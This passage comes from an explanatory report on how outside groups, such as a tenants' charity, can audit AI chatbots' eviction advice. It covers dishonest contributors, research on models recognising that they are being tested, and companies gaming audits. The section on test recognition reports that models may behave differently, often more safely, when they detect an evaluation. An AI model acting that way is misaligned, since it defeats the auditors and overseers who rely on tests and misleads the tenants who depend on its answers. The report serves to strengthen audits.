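With no defense, two dishonest contributors among 22 were enough to produce a false "fair" verdict every time. The alternatives did worse than AUDITOPUS overall, partly because they treat honest contributors with unusual cases as suspicious. AUDITOPUS did worst on the 6-point gap, where a small error is enough to reverse the verdict. With 19 dishonest contributors, it got that verdict wrong in 20 percent of the audits.

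These results depend on the assumption that the company can't recognize the queries, which the experiment did not test. The method also looks for inconsistency, so it offers less protection against a contributor whose false reports are consistent over time. Small groups would struggle to use it at this scale, because each audit of the biographies used about 95,000 or more of them. A network of tenants' groups could still compare each member's new results with its old ones, and ask members to show the original answers when the figures change sharply.

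### Models that notice a test

A model may follow its rules more closely in a test, or break them because a simulated action has no real consequences. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use by asking them to classify 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors. But the results don't show whether a model would notice a test without being asked, or act differently if it did.

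Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. It also cites an experiment in which adding such remarks to open models' reasoning, or removing them, had at most small effects on the answers. A model that never mentions a test may still process it differently. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal values of all six models it studied distinguished test prompts from real ones. Recognition can also prevent an auditor from reaching a conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment because the model appeared to recognize the test.

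A model recognizing that it is being tested is probably a smaller problem for factual audits. A model that lacks the correct eviction deadline can't supply it just because the question looks like a test, though it might search more thoroughly or add more warnings. Recognition matters more for behavior that a model can easily change, such as refusing a dangerous request, which GAO tested covertly.

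Questions drawn from real use may make a spot check harder to recognize because they lack the usual signs of a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of traditional tests and real conversations. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every type of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations. Obvious features, such as exam-style wording, seemed to give the tests away. The researchers then took real conversations, removed the last reply and had the model write a new one. On three measures of test recognition, the rates for these conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real use.

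The setting can also reveal a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute took tasks from its staff's real work with a coding tool and ran them in a test environment, to separate clues in the task from clues in the setting. An auditor who uses the consumer app avoids an artificial setting, so the main concern is that the wording of the questions could reveal the test.

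Outsiders rarely have access to a company's recent conversations, but old public chats are a usable, though weak, substitute. Williams and colleagues tested this with WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. Their estimates of how often newer models misbehaved were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat estimates also correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

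The tenants' charity could get better questions from its own helpline. With callers' consent, it could use their questions with identifying details removed but the original wording kept, including spelling mistakes and irrelevant details. It could also use Li and colleagues' open software to check whether models classify its questions as tests. Answers to realistic questions would take longer to mark, because a question that leaves out the city or the type of lease may not have a single right answer.

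### Whether manipulation makes outside checks worthless

An audit can still be informative even if a company has many ways to distort it. A company has no reason to make its own product look worse, so preparation and special treatment will usually lower the error rate an auditor finds. If the charity finds that 10 percent of answers are wrong and has marked them correctly, the rate for ordinary tenants is more likely to be higher than lower. A good result is therefore weaker evidence than a bad one, and a ranking is weaker still, because one company may have prepared more than its rivals.

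Some distortions are also harder to carry out or hide than they appear. A company can easily correct published answers, but it would then do better on old questions than on new ones. To do well on a sealed reserve of questions, it would have to improve its answers about eviction in general, which would help tenants too. To give auditors special treatment, staff would have to identify their accounts and maintain a separate set of responses. Any of those employees could report it, and comparing the auditors' responses with those from members' accounts could expose it.

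An outsider is unlikely to detect a distortion without a second set of answers to compare, as when the company runs the test itself and sends back only a file of results. If a model behaves well whenever a question resembles a test, and all the questions the auditor can think of resemble tests, the results will look consistent but be wrong. Detecting either problem may require access to the company's records or the model's internals.

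A company could also improve its product for everyone before an expected audit and let it get worse afterwards. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues call one-time audits inherently limited for this reason. Unannounced repeat audits would make this more expensive, since the company would have to keep the better version running all year. Between audits, the charity can ask tenants to send in the advice they receive. If several tenants received wrong answers to questions that the chatbot answered correctly in the audit, the charity has good reason to test it again using their accounts.
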